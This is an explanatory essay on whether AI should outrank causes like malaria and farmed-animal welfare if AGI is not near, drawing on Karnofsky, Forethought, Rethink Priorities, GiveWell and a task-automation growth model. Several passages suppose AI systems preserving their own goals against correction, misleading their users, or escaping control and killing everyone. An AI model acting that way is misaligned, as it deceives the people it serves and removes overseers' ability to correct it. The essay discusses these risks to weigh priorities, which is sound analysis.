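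### What the broader case gives up

A donor who relies on a wider class of outcomes has to accept that some of them are less grave. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky worried about accidents in which a highly capable, autonomous system pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. But he thought a globally catastrophic accident was plausible only with certain kinds of AI, not with everything he would call transformative. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) makes a similar distinction. It uses "transformative" more loosely than Karnofsky, applying it to the wide adoption of existing AI, but adds that AI smarter than humans would plausibly also be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals. An outcome that a capable system is defending would be much harder to reverse.

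The risk of misuse depends less on AI being general. Karnofsky thought that if AI sped up the development of a powerful enough technology, an authoritarian government or a terrorist group could do almost unlimited damage with it, and the AI involved might be good at only one science. He tentatively ranked job losses from automation below misuse and accidents, because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. So a donor who shares his views and stops expecting AGI would keep much of the concern about misuse and the lesser concern about job losses, but lose much of the concern about accidents.

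The lower the stakes without AGI, the more likely transformative AI must be for AI work to remain the priority. The donor who scores malaria work at 3 will still prefer AI work after ruling out AGI only if its expected score is above 3. If AI work would score 10 in a world transformed by less general AI and 0 otherwise, the donor must think that transformation more than 30% likely. If it would score only 5 in that world, because the worst accidents could not happen, the probability must be above 60%. That is a high probability to give a change as large as the industrial revolution.

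High stakes are also not enough if nobody can affect the outcome. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that a technology can change the world enormously and still offer little leverage over the long-term future. He said that having leverage means finding an outcome that could still go either way but, once settled, would last far into the future, for better or worse. He asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well in a way that people would still notice, and could not find much. This complicates the argument from transformative AI, because Karnofsky used the industrial revolution as the standard for defining the term.

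Garfinkel's test is a longtermist one, though. The same Englishman might have done a great deal for people in his own century by campaigning for safer factories and cleaner water. Garfinkel still thought AI safety and governance were far more promising than most ways to improve the long-term future, partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on them with that aim.

### The grand challenges without near-term AGI

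MacAskill and Moorhouse list the "grand challenges" that an intelligence explosion would bring. Their list can help test how much of the concern about AGI would remain if it came long after 2030. At least five of the challenges remain in a weaker form. AI already in use can help people carry out cyberattacks and guide weapons. A few companies control the most capable models and the chips they run on, which concentrates power. Governments use AI to watch their opponents, which could entrench a regime and its values. Competition between companies and between states rewards those who take risks with safety, and a rise in productivity could enrich a small group instead of the public. Other challenges, such as deciding who should own resources in space, seem much less urgent without an explosion.

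These weaker forms matter partly for the harm they do directly, and perhaps also because they damage the institutions that would have to manage AGI when it comes. A country would be worse at deciding how much power to give an AI if surveillance had destroyed its free press, or if mass unemployment had destroyed trust in its government.

The argument about institutions doesn't require near-term AGI, but it still depends on AGI, since the damage has its largest effect only if AGI eventually arrives. The argument is also weaker the later AGI arrives. If AGI is thirty years away, a bad regime has time to fall and be replaced by a better one, and good institutions have time to decay after a donor has paid to strengthen them. The argument is therefore strongest for changes that happen a few years before AGI or are hard to reverse.

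### Three paths to advanced AI

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, argues for setting priorities based on how early changes from AI affect later ones. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper considers how AI might *first* have a major impact, and its candidates include faster growth, medical research, persuasive misinformation, centralised control of armies and cheap attack drones. Not all of these would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Whichever comes first may change who has power, how people think about AI and which tools they have, and so change what is worth doing about later developments. The paper illustrates this with three hypothetical paths.

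In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. Superintelligent systems, possibly beyond anyone's control, then appear while institutions are still much like today's. On this path, it is especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and it may be worth preparing for a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other problems can wait for superintelligent AI to help with them, as long as the first such systems are aligned and safe.

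In a *turbocharged economy*, AI carries out increasingly ambitious tasks and drives growth in many industries. Research speeds up but still needs humans. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. Many people lose their jobs, others become extremely rich, and an intelligence explosion begins only later. By then society might be richer, more experienced with AI and more willing to pay for safety, or it might be in turmoil, with small elites making the important decisions in secret. Useful work would include developing technical and legal rules for AI agents, and helping to keep power balanced and liberal governments legitimate.

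On the *epistemics first* path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, and becomes part of the background, as search engines and social media have. If the change goes well, people will understand their situation far better than anyone can now, and large groups may be able to reach agreements that are impossible today. Forethought therefore recommends preparing plans that require ambitious coordination and putting less effort into plans that rely on how decisions are made today. It also recommends studying how AI assistants might mislead their users and how to measure which ones deserve trust.

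All three paths eventually lead to very advanced AI. They support the claim that what to do *now* depends on more than when AGI will arrive, but they don't show that AGI is unimportant. The comparison is also only between kinds of AI work, so it leaves open how any of that work compares with malaria work.

Forethought sees two ways to influence early changes. People can try to make a given change turn out well, for instance by building better versions of a technology or reforming the institutions that will use it, or they can try to alter the order of the changes. The silent path looks unusually dangerous because people would face superintelligence without the help that earlier AI could have given them. If that path is fairly likely but not inevitable, it might help to speed up uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence, such as coordination tools.

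It may not be possible to separate such tools from general progress. A system that helps governments negotiate may run on the same general model that companies use to write software and do AI research, and demand for the first use may help pay for the second. A donor who wanted to change the order would have to find tools that work well on existing models and that companies are not already racing to build.

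The order may also create dangers. When Lizka Vaintrob presented the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that governments would probably get powerful strategy tools before the public did. An authoritarian government could use them to make its hold on power permanent, without spreading misinformation and perhaps without anyone knowing the tools existed. Vaintrob shared the worry and agreed that it matters who gets access to the tools and who adopts them, as well as how they work.

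Another reply in the same discussion contained a partial defence. Checking whether a proposal would concentrate power is often easier than devising one that would, so defenders may have an advantage if plans are mostly visible. They may lose that advantage if planners can disguise their plans, and the reply was inconclusive. On this reasoning, the epistemics-first path looks safer than the silent one only if access is reasonably widespread, so a donor who wants to bring that path about would have to work on access too.

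### Whether to focus on AGI anyway

Forethought argues that, even if AGI matters most, concentrating on it and ignoring the earlier changes amounts to a bet on something close to the silent path, unless the same work would be best on every path. Forethought considers two beliefs that might justify the bet.

Forethought doubts that AGI will come too fast for anything else to change the world first, because today's systems already seem nearly able to power important changes and technology seldom advances in large jumps. People can take time to adopt a new technology, but they may also adopt it suddenly once it is good enough. These are reasons to expect *some* important change before AGI, but they don't show that the change would be as large as the industrial revolution.

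The other belief is that people who already worry about AI can do the most good on the silent path, because hardly anyone else would be paying attention and conditions would still be much like today's. Forethought accepts that neglect makes their work there more valuable. But it thinks some of the other paths offer extra leverage too, and that in practice these people often aren't well placed to help on the silent one. It suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because a world like today's with AGI added is easier to picture than one that AI has already changed, though it doesn't call a focus on that path clearly wrong.

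Vaintrob argued more strongly on the forum that if people prepare for AGI assuming the world will be normal, and it isn't, most of their preparation could be roughly worthless. They might wish they had planned for governments that couldn't cope, or for a public that suddenly demanded action.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord writes that by 2035 unemployment might have reached double digits, the leading AI companies might have gone bankrupt and been replaced, and China might have overtaken the West in chips. He concludes that people who take later dates seriously should be less keen on plans tailored to the details of today's world. This advice also applies to work on early changes, which has to deal with particular companies, laws and technologies. For example, a rule for AI agents that fits the products of 2026 could be out of date by 2030, whether or not AGI has arrived.

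### Work with an expiration date

The most serious objection to this position is that advanced AI will redo whatever people do before it arrives. *The future will be weirder than that*, a forum post about animal advocacy, applies this objection to projects that a fund for AI and animals wanted to support, including workshops to teach charity staff to use AI. According to the post, the projects aren't all bad, but they have "an expiration date". The workshops, for example, will become less useful as AI becomes easier to use, and pointless once it does the staff's work better than they can. The post recommends funding work on questions about superintelligence over work aimed at the probably short period before AGI.

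In the comments, its author softened the conclusion, agreeing that AGI isn't guaranteed to come soon and that planning for a world without it has value. But the objection about expiry still applies to any work whose benefits AGI would cut short or reproduce at almost no cost.

The usual reply is that people alive now have a comparative advantage in working on the first transformation, since people who live after it can work only on the later ones. More people will probably be paying attention to AI by then, and AI may do much of the research, so present work on distant problems might be a tiny share of the total. Forethought adds that early changes are easier to predict.

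The argument comes from a model by Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared work on AI safety that assumes human-level AI will arrive within 20 years ("soon") with work that assumes it will take 20 to 70 years ("later"). Because nobody knows how hard the problem is, he assumed that each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra hour is then worth half as much when the total effort is twice as large. This gives:

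value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total effort if later ÷ total effort if soon)

"Relevance" allows for how poorly people can judge today what will be useful later. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, estimated each ratio, and their medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was much less likely to arrive soon than later, but by their estimates an hour of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as an hour on the later one, because many more people would have time to work on the later case.

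The result can easily reverse. One researcher put the last ratio at 1.4 instead of 10, which would lower the answer to about 0.5 and favour later work. Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work done now attracts more work in future. In that model, the median estimates imply that later work is about one and a half times as valuable as work done soon. He thought the truth probably lay between the two models, and took them mainly as evidence that neither kind of work is vastly more valuable than the other.

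The argument fits early transformations less well than early AGI. Cotton-Barratt compared two dates for the same catastrophe, so he could leave the stakes out of the formula. Rapid AI-driven economic growth and a later takeover by superintelligent AI are different events, so comparing them requires another factor for how much each one matters. If handling the economic change well is worth a hundredth as much as handling superintelligence well, a tenfold advantage in neglectedness doesn't make up the difference. People working now have a comparative advantage in the early work because later people can't do it, but that doesn't establish that the work is worth doing.

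The reply also fails when work on the later problem has to begin early. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), agreed that people see distant problems poorly, and thought that specific research done decades ahead could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But he listed kinds of work that gain from an early start, such as correcting a movement's course, training people and recruiting others. Some research also has to be done in many successive stages, and adding people at the end can't fully replace the missing years. Someone who leaves AGI safety to the people of 2035 assumes that they will have enough time and a research field to join. If those people plan to rely on AI for the research, they will also need AI they can trust, which may depend on earlier safety work.

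Forethought accepts part of this. It warns against working on whatever comes first, because small changes tend to come before large ones and some preparations for later changes have to start early. The objection about expiry is therefore strong against work that AGI would do better, such as a training course or a policy report that nobody acts on in time, but much weaker against work that affects who controls AGI and what limits they accept. Later AI may be able to write a far better agreement than one made in 2029, but if the 2029 agreement prevents one company or government from gaining sole control of the most capable systems, it will have changed who uses that later AI.

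## The case that neither kind of AI overturns other causes

The objection about expiry applies to other causes as well as to AI work. If AI will soon eradicate malaria or make cheap meat without animals, people who hand out bed nets or campaign against cages for hens may be wasting their effort. By 2025 this view was common enough among charity workers and funders that the Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, examined it in detail. The team accepted that AI would probably change the world greatly, perhaps soon, but concluded that much work on other causes would still be worthwhile.

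### Undercutting and outweighing

The team asked only whether AI *undercuts* other causes, that is, makes work on them less valuable. It did not ask whether AI *outweighs* them, that is, whether work on AI is worth more even if the other work keeps its value.

Suppose a donor scores malaria work at 3 and AI work at 2. If she learns that a cheap vaccine designed by AI will end malaria within two years, she might lower her score for malaria work to 1, in which case AI has undercut malaria work. If she learns instead that AI safety research achieves more than she thought, she might raise her score for AI work to 10 and leave malaria work at 3, so that AI outweighs malaria work without undercutting it.

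AI work comes first in her ranking either way, but only the news about the vaccine matters to people who would never work on AI. A foundation whose charter restricts it to health should reconsider its malaria grants when it hears about the vaccine, but has no reason to change anything when it hears the news about safety research.

### Three arguments that AI makes other work pointless

In *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, Albert (2025) made the optimistic argument that anyone who expects superintelligence should expect it to solve global poverty, pandemics and animal suffering if it shares human values. Money should therefore go towards making sure it shares them. A commenter replied that even if AGI were certain to eradicate every disease in five years, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them.

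The team at Rethink Priorities agreed, and added that after a solution is invented, somebody still has to make it reliable, pay for it, get it past regulators and persuade people to use it. Excellent drugs for HIV already exist, for example, but political changes in the United States removed much of the funding and infrastructure for delivering them. The team therefore thinks AI is most likely to solve a problem alone when success depends mainly on invention and nobody is using AI to resist the solution. Meat companies will use AI to defend factory farming, whereas no industry will use it to defend malaria. An aligned AI might even help the meat companies, since most people now buy meat from factory farms and an AI that follows people's preferences could make those farms more efficient.

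The team admitted that its doubts might reflect a failure of imagination, because a superintelligence might be far better than people at persuasion and construction as well as invention. The point about children who would die in the next five years is harder to dismiss, because it holds however capable later AI turns out to be.

The pessimistic argument is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. The team compared it with the threat of nuclear war, which would also make most other work pointless but which few people treat as a reason to stop that work. The two threats differ in degree. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons. Even at 1 in 10, the other causes keep about nine tenths of their value, so malaria work that scored 3 would still score 2.7. A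 project that delivers its benefits before the catastrophe would lose less.

The pessimistic argument therefore gives little reason to think AI undercuts other causes, unless catastrophe is nearly certain and close. It is much stronger support for the view that AI outweighs them, because a 1 in 10 chance of losing everything is worth a great deal of effort to reduce.

The third argument is that, whether the outcome is good or bad, AI will change institutions, prices and politics so much that plans made today will fail. On this view, charities should save their money and wait until conditions settle. The team replied that some knowledge will last, such as what causes chickens to suffer. They added that a cause that stops work loses its experts and may have nobody left when the waiting ends. They also argued that someone who has no idea whether AI will help or hinder a plan can treat the possibilities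 as cancelling out, which leaves the plan as good as it was.

The reply about cancelling out seems too generous. A plan usually depends on many conditions, such as a particular law, company or supply chain, so a large random change is more likely to break it than to improve it. One commenter similarly doubted that projects people chose without considering AI would often look better once they considered it. The team answered with the example of controls on the ingredients of biological weapons, which do only modest good while few people know how to make the weapons but would do much more if AI spread that knowledge. Such cases exist but are probably a minority.

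These arguments depend on different kinds of AI. The optimistic argument, that AI will solve nearly every problem, requires something close to superintelligence. A narrow system could design a malaria vaccine and weaken the case for bed nets without affecting factory farming. The version of the pessimistic argument in which misaligned AI kills everyone also requires a very capable and fairly general system. The argument for waiting requires only disruption, and AI that transformed employment or agriculture could disrupt a charity's plans while still lacking many human abilities. A donor who stops expecting AGI should therefore give up most of the optimistic and pessimistic arguments but keep some of the argument for waiting.

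### What the arguments have in common

According to the team, all three arguments rest on the same premises:

1. The value of the future depends on how the AI revolution goes, and other causes have little effect of their own.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the AI revolution go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety and alignment research, helps it go well.

The team conceded that this version is too strong, since someone can think AI matters most without thinking everything else is useless. But it shows what a person has to believe to dismiss every other cause.

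The premise that everything depends on the AI revolution is easiest to accept if the revolution is a single event that ends in either utopia or extinction. The team thought it would more likely be many events, spread over years and across countries, with different effects in different places. It cited Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, unless something unforeseeable happened, one of three outcomes would occur by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of them did, and older tools such as diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter. But one failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, which has more ways to change the world than nuclear weapons did because it could do research and replace workers.

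This premise is also the one that depends most on AGI. If AI transformed several industries but left people to run governments, farms and clinics, work on those institutions would still have effects of its own. The premise would be much more plausible if AI could do all of that work better and more cheaply than people, though it would still matter how long the change took.

It is doubtful that only direct work on AI helps, with or without AGI. International cooperation on tracking diseases might provide a model and some staff for cooperation on AI. If AI systems learn values from what people write and do, then animal advocates who change human attitudes may also change how AI treats animals. The team did not claim that these indirect routes are the best ways to make the arrival of AI go better. A donor whose only aim was to make AI safe would need much more evidence before funding disease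 surveillance.

The team also warned that AI work doesn't become good just because other work becomes bad. If the future is too unpredictable to justify a campaign against cages, it may also be too unpredictable to justify many AI policies. Work meant to make AI safe can also speed up its development, and the team noted that concern about AI risk had helped motivate people to found and fund AI companies.

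### Why outweighing may matter more

The most serious objection to the team's analysis, made by a commenter, is that AI could outweigh other causes without making them less valuable. He agreed that much other work is about as valuable as before. But he thought the main argument for prioritising AI was always that working on it does far more good than working on anything else, because AI is a very big deal. If that is true, it makes little difference whether malaria work keeps 100% of its value or 60%.

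The team answered that it had deliberately chosen a narrower, more manageable question. It doubted that AI always outweighs other causes and suggested that some large projects on factory farming or climate change might compete, but it did not try to prove this.

Another commenter thought the team had attacked an extreme view and ignored the moderate view that AI might cut the value of other causes by 50 to 90%. The team accepted that this was possible for many projects but opposed using any single figure, because AI also makes some problems worse, which raises the value of working on them.

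Such a cut changes the ranking only if the other cause was ahead of AI before it. If AI work scores 10 and malaria work 3, cutting malaria's score by 70% leaves the order unchanged. If AI work scores 2, the same cut takes malaria work from 3 to 0.9 and puts AI first. Undercutting can therefore be a crux only for people who would otherwise rank another cause above AI. For everyone else, it affects how to divide a budget or which projects to choose within a cause.

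Rethink Priorities (2026) has since tried the full comparison. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses an explicit model to divide donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports that the fund has given away more than $700,000. The model reduces the value of work on animals, biological risks and nuclear weapons by 40% to allow for the effects of AI. When commenters asked where the 40% came from, the reply was that it was a judgement based partly on informal conversations with several people who work on AI or on comparing causes.

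Raising the discount from 40% to 90% barely changed the model's allocation to animals and added little to its allocation to AI work. This suggests that the split depends on the other inputs, such as how much weight to give animals and how to treat risky bets. The result applies only to that model. A donor who gave AI work a much higher score would get a different split at any discount.

### AI as a normal technology

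*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest defence of the claim that the transition will be slow. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool people can control, and that its effects will arrive through familiar and mostly gradual processes. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

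Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, their adoption by individuals and firms, and the wider changes that let an economy benefit from them. Each stage has its own limits. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working around them, which took decades. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, firms and regulators have good reason to move slowly. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve much faster.

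They think nobody can predict which dangers will appear, so they recommend resilience, which means helping society withstand many kinds of shock. For example, they prefer strengthening defences against cyberattacks to keeping powerful models in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and create new weak points. Much of this work would be useful whether or not AGI arrives. A hospital that can keep treating patients after its computers fail is better prepared for an attack by either a criminal or an AI.

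Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that people often adopt AI without waiting for institutions to approve it. Doctors and lawyers were already using general-purpose chatbots at work while official systems were still under discussion. Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to constrain AI companies, which can use their own systems for research as soon as they build them. If that research quickly led to AI that could run firms and laboratories by itself, the decades it took to rebuild factories around electric motors would be a poor guide to how quickly AI would spread.

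Later in 2025, people from both sides published a joint statement agreeing that AI short of a strong form of AGI would be a normal technology, and that strong AGI, if it arrived in the near future, would not be. So for them near-term AGI is a crux. If it doesn't arrive soon, they expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, and a donor would have less reason to abandon other causes. But "normal" includes changes as large as electrification. Those would be smaller than what Karnofsky called transformative, but still big enough to alter many charities' plans.

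AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, objects to AGI-centred priorities on other grounds. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that people talk about AGI as if it were inevitable, when societies could choose to promote or avoid it. They also think that multiplying guesses about extinction by huge numbers of future people gives a false impression of precision and neglects rights and justice because they are hard to quantify.

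Like the worry about fanaticism, their criticism has less force against someone who thinks extinction is likely or who cares only about people alive today. Loi and colleagues also want attention to move mainly to the present harms of AI, such as discrimination and election misinformation. If they are right, the priorities within AI work change, but it is still unsettled how AI work compares with work on malaria.

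### How much of a project's value would survive

A simple model shows why the answer differs so much between projects. Suppose a project would do the same amount of good every year for T years, unless AI supersedes it first by solving the problem, breaking the plan or causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the risk of this is constant, at a yearly rate h. The chance that the project is still doing good after t years is e^(−ht). The average of this chance over the T years is the share of the benefits that a donor should expect to keep:

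expected share kept = (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ (hT)

At a rate of 0.05, AI has a 39% chance of superseding the project within ten years, and at a rate of 0.2 it has an 86% chance.

| Length of the project's benefits | Share kept at h = 0.05 | Share kept at h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 93% | 75% |
| 10 years | 79% | 43% |
| 30 years | 52% | 17% |

Even a donor who expects AI to overturn almost everything within ten years should discount a three-year project by only a quarter, but a thirty-year project by more than four fifths. That difference can change which project ranks higher within a cause. If a thirty-year project looks twice as good as a three-year one before allowing for AI, it can keep a small lead at a lower discount rate, but at this donor's rate it is worth less than half as much as the three-year project.

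The rate h is the chance per year that AI supersedes a project, which can differ from the chance per year that AGI arrives. AGI might take years to affect a village clinic, and might never affect some projects at all. If AGI arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, a thirty-year project keeps a 17% share if AGI supersedes it immediately, but 50% if that always takes ten years. Slow adoption therefore matters a lot for long projects, even on very short forecasts of AGI. Less general AI can also supersede a project before AGI exists, which increases h.

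The formula leaves out several things that could matter more than the exact value of h. It does not allow for AI making a project more valuable, as with the controls on weapon ingredients. It also treats every superseded year as a complete loss, although AI might only reduce the benefit. And it cannot show whether AI work outweighs the project, because it does not include the value of AI work.

When a project saves lives, its value can depend on what happens after the project ends. A malaria cure in 2032 would make later bed nets unnecessary, but it would not undo the benefit to a child whom a net saved in 2027. If AI later improved medicine, that child might live much longer than people do now, so saving her would have been worth more than the usual estimate. If AI killed everyone in 2035, she would have gained only eight years. A donor who counts lives saved can assess a net over the three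 years it lasts, but one who counts the years of life gained has to consider how AI might lengthen or shorten the rest of the child's life.

### Global health

Global health projects differ in how soon their benefits arrive. Insecticide-treated nets last about three years, so most of their effect comes quickly. Deworming is cheap and quick to deliver, but much of its estimated value comes from treated children earning more as adults.

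In *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, GiveWell, which looks for programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, says it expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total. It aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new money for malaria from 2027 through 2032, a period in which many of the forecasters discussed above think AGI could arrive. It says the amount will depend on its funding, how well malaria programmes can grow and what governments want. Its current AI projects include a tool that checks GiveWell's research for errors.

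The forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that GiveWell's estimates gave too little weight to transformative AI. At the time, GiveWell reduced the value of future benefits by 4% a year. Of this, 1.7 points reflected rising incomes, which make later gains less valuable, 0.9 points reflected benefits that compound over time, and the remaining 1.4 points reflected uncertainty about whether the benefits would arrive at all. The post argued that 1.4 points was too low even if AI were the only thing that could radically change the world. The estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities would fall by 19% if the total rate rose to 5%, and by 45 to 46% if it rose to 7%.

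AGI could weaken the case for deworming in two ways. If it made everyone rich, the higher earnings expected from deworming would matter less, and if it made human labour nearly worthless, those earnings would never come. It would weaken the case for bed nets much less, at least as a way of preventing deaths in the next few years.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason was that it expected more money from other donors later, so it made sense to save lives now while good opportunities were cheaper. AI was a secondary reason. If transformative AI arrives soon and goes well, the world could become so much richer that there is less need for health charity, so a funder with a fixed sum for health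 should spend it sooner. Two of Coefficient Giving's senior staff disagree about how soon such AI will arrive, and the organisation is also rapidly expanding its work on AI.

So a forecast that weakens the case for future health work can increase spending on it now. Coefficient Giving's decision shows that a large funder can take transformative AI seriously without concluding that it makes malaria work pointless. But Coefficient Giving funds both health and AI, and it started with a separate budget for health, so the decision isn't evidence that health ranks above AI.

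Non-general AI would change the work in another way. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, published in June 2026, offers $10 to $30 million for projects that prepare global health for a world that AI has changed drastically but not catastrophically. It uses "transformative AI" for a range of outcomes, some of which might be smaller than the industrial revolution. In one scenario, AI compresses decades of biomedical progress into a few years. Laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing would speed up much less than drug design, so they would hold up new treatments. AI would then undercut some laboratory research, but trial sites and regulators in poor countries, and the people who get treatments to patients, would be more valuable than they are now.

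In a less hopeful scenario, AI takes over call centres and outsourced software work, and factories move back to rich countries. Poor countries lose the industries that made other countries richer, along with the taxes that pay for their clinics. The poorest countries would then become poorer and need more health charity. A donor who had cut health spending because they expected AI to make everyone rich would have made a serious mistake.

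Some of the change has already begun. In late 2025, Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues began the review in *AI for Health* by analysing 258 organisations that were already using AI in health. Coefficient Giving treats such tools separately from its call for proposals on AI's wider effects on health and incomes. It is offering $10 to $30 million through that call, which is 1 to 3% of the $1 billion it is giving to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. It is still exploring what AI means for health and has not rebuilt its health programme in response.

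### Farmed animals

The case for continuing as before is weaker for farmed animals. Many campaigns take years to win and are supposed to bring benefits for decades afterwards. AI might also remove the reason for keeping farmed animals, or make it cheaper to keep far more of them.

Writers often use "transformative AI" for something close to AGI. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, for example, defines the term by how broadly skilled the AI is. *The future will be weirder than that* claims that such AI leaves no plausible future with factory farms. Anyone who agrees will see little point in campaigns that pay off after the AI arrives.

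Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) wrote *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* for the animal charity Anima International. They expect little about the world in 2035 to be as it is today, but they see no case yet for radical changes to animal advocacy. They advise deciding whether a project is meant to help animals before or after AI transforms the world, and judging it accordingly.

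For projects meant to help before the transformation, they recommend counting only the benefits that arrive in time. A rough version of this rule ignores any benefits more than ten years away. One estimate of the charity's work in Poland assumed that companies' promises to improve animal welfare would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. The median fell to 9 years with a discount for AI that Vaintrob and West thought more realistic but did not strongly endorse. Promises that take effect quickly still look worthwhile under this rule, but a campaign that needs fifteen years to win its first reform does not.

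A commenter thought Vaintrob and West discounted later benefits too heavily. He listed six possible futures for 2050, including one without physical humans, one in which people eat quite different food, and one in which AI changes society radically but McDonald's survives. In three of the six, a promise by McDonald's to stop using eggs from caged hens would still matter, and he did not think those three were obviously less likely than the rest. If he is right, a donor should count perhaps half of the later benefits instead of none. Vaintrob and West's ten-year rule makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain that a transformation will come and will break most existing promises.

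Vaintrob and West want a specific reason to expect a lasting effect from projects meant to help after the transformation. They are not persuaded by the argument that there could be so many future animals that even a tiny chance of helping them is worth taking, because a badly understood project might just as easily do harm. For example, if advocates taught an AI detailed rules for treating farmed hens well, the AI might preserve farming that would otherwise have disappeared, in order to apply the rules. Vaintrob and West are more hopeful about preventing laws that would keep farming going after it had lost its economic purpose, but they found no such project ready for large grants.

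Their advice changes the ranking of projects *within* animal welfare. They did not compare animal welfare with AI safety or global health, so their advice does not cover whether a donor should leave the cause.

If AI transforms agriculture without becoming general, people will still pass laws, run companies and choose what to eat. AI might design a much cheaper way to grow meat from cells. One commenter on the Rethink Priorities analysis thought that companies could then build many factories at once and satisfy demand within a couple of years. The team agreed that building the factories might not be the main obstacle, but worried more that people would refuse the meat or that laws would prevent its sale. It was unsure how long this resistance would last if the meat were far cheaper. Campaigns to change attitudes and laws would therefore keep much of their value, and might become more valuable.

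The same technology could make matters worse. Precision livestock farming uses sensors, cameras and software to monitor animals and manage them with less labour. It might detect illness earlier, or let farmers keep more animals in worse conditions at lower cost. The Rethink Priorities team suggested that efforts to ban harmful forms of it would look much better to a donor who took AI into account. Vaintrob and West did not recommend such campaigns, mainly because they could take years to succeed.

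Funders have not settled whether AI overturns other causes. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that groups it supports won better conditions for hundreds of millions of chickens in Europe. Its grants to these groups belong to the same portfolio as its health work, and *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced that the whole portfolio would expand in 2026 and 2027. Coefficient Giving said it was expanding because it expected more money from other donors, not because it had a new view of how AI would affect animals.

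The disagreement about precision farming is partly about how long the period before AGI will last. A campaign that takes eight years to win a ban could protect animals for decades if farming continues under less general AI. But if AGI arrives in the ninth year and ends animal farming soon afterwards, the campaign will have achieved almost nothing.

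## Whether economic transformation needs nearly full automation

The tasks that AI cannot do might prevent it from transforming the economy, however well it does everything else. If so, AI could not realistically transform economic growth without being general, and a donor who stopped expecting AGI should also stop expecting economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The tasks that AI cannot do matter less if more of something else can make up for them. Farmers can replace hand weeding with weedkiller, so economists call hand weeding and weedkiller substitutes. A hospital that lacks anaesthetists cannot replace them with extra surgeons, so the two kinds of work are complements. When tasks are complements, a task that AI cannot do becomes a bottleneck for all the others.

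### The ceiling on partial automation

Suppose a firm designs houses, and each design involves ten tasks that take equally long, from measuring the site to getting planning permission. Ten people share the work. AI then takes over nine of the tasks at no cost. If all ten people move to the tenth task, the firm can finish ten times as many designs as before. Further improvements in AI at the other nine tasks cannot raise that number, because people still have to do the tenth task for every design.

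The same reasoning applies to a whole economy in which no task can substitute for another. If AI takes over a share *a* of the tasks, people can do 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as much of each remaining task, so output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times its original level.

Real economies allow some substitution. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people use more of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. At σ = 0, they always use tasks in the same proportions. If every task is equally important, and x is the amount of a task that people or machines do, a standard formula for output is:

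output = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is between 0 and 1, ρ is negative, and the ceiling follows in four steps:

1. Before AI, people spread their labour L evenly, so x = L for every task and output is L.
2. AI then does a share a of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. As x grows without limit, x^ρ shrinks to zero, so these tasks add nothing to the average.
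3. People spread the same labour over the remaining tasks, so x = L ÷ (1 − a) for each of them.
4. Output becomes ((1 − a) × (L ÷ (1 − a))^ρ)^(1/ρ). Dividing this by L and simplifying gives the largest possible rise:

highest possible output ÷ original output = (1 ÷ (1 − a))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 (no substitution) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
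| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

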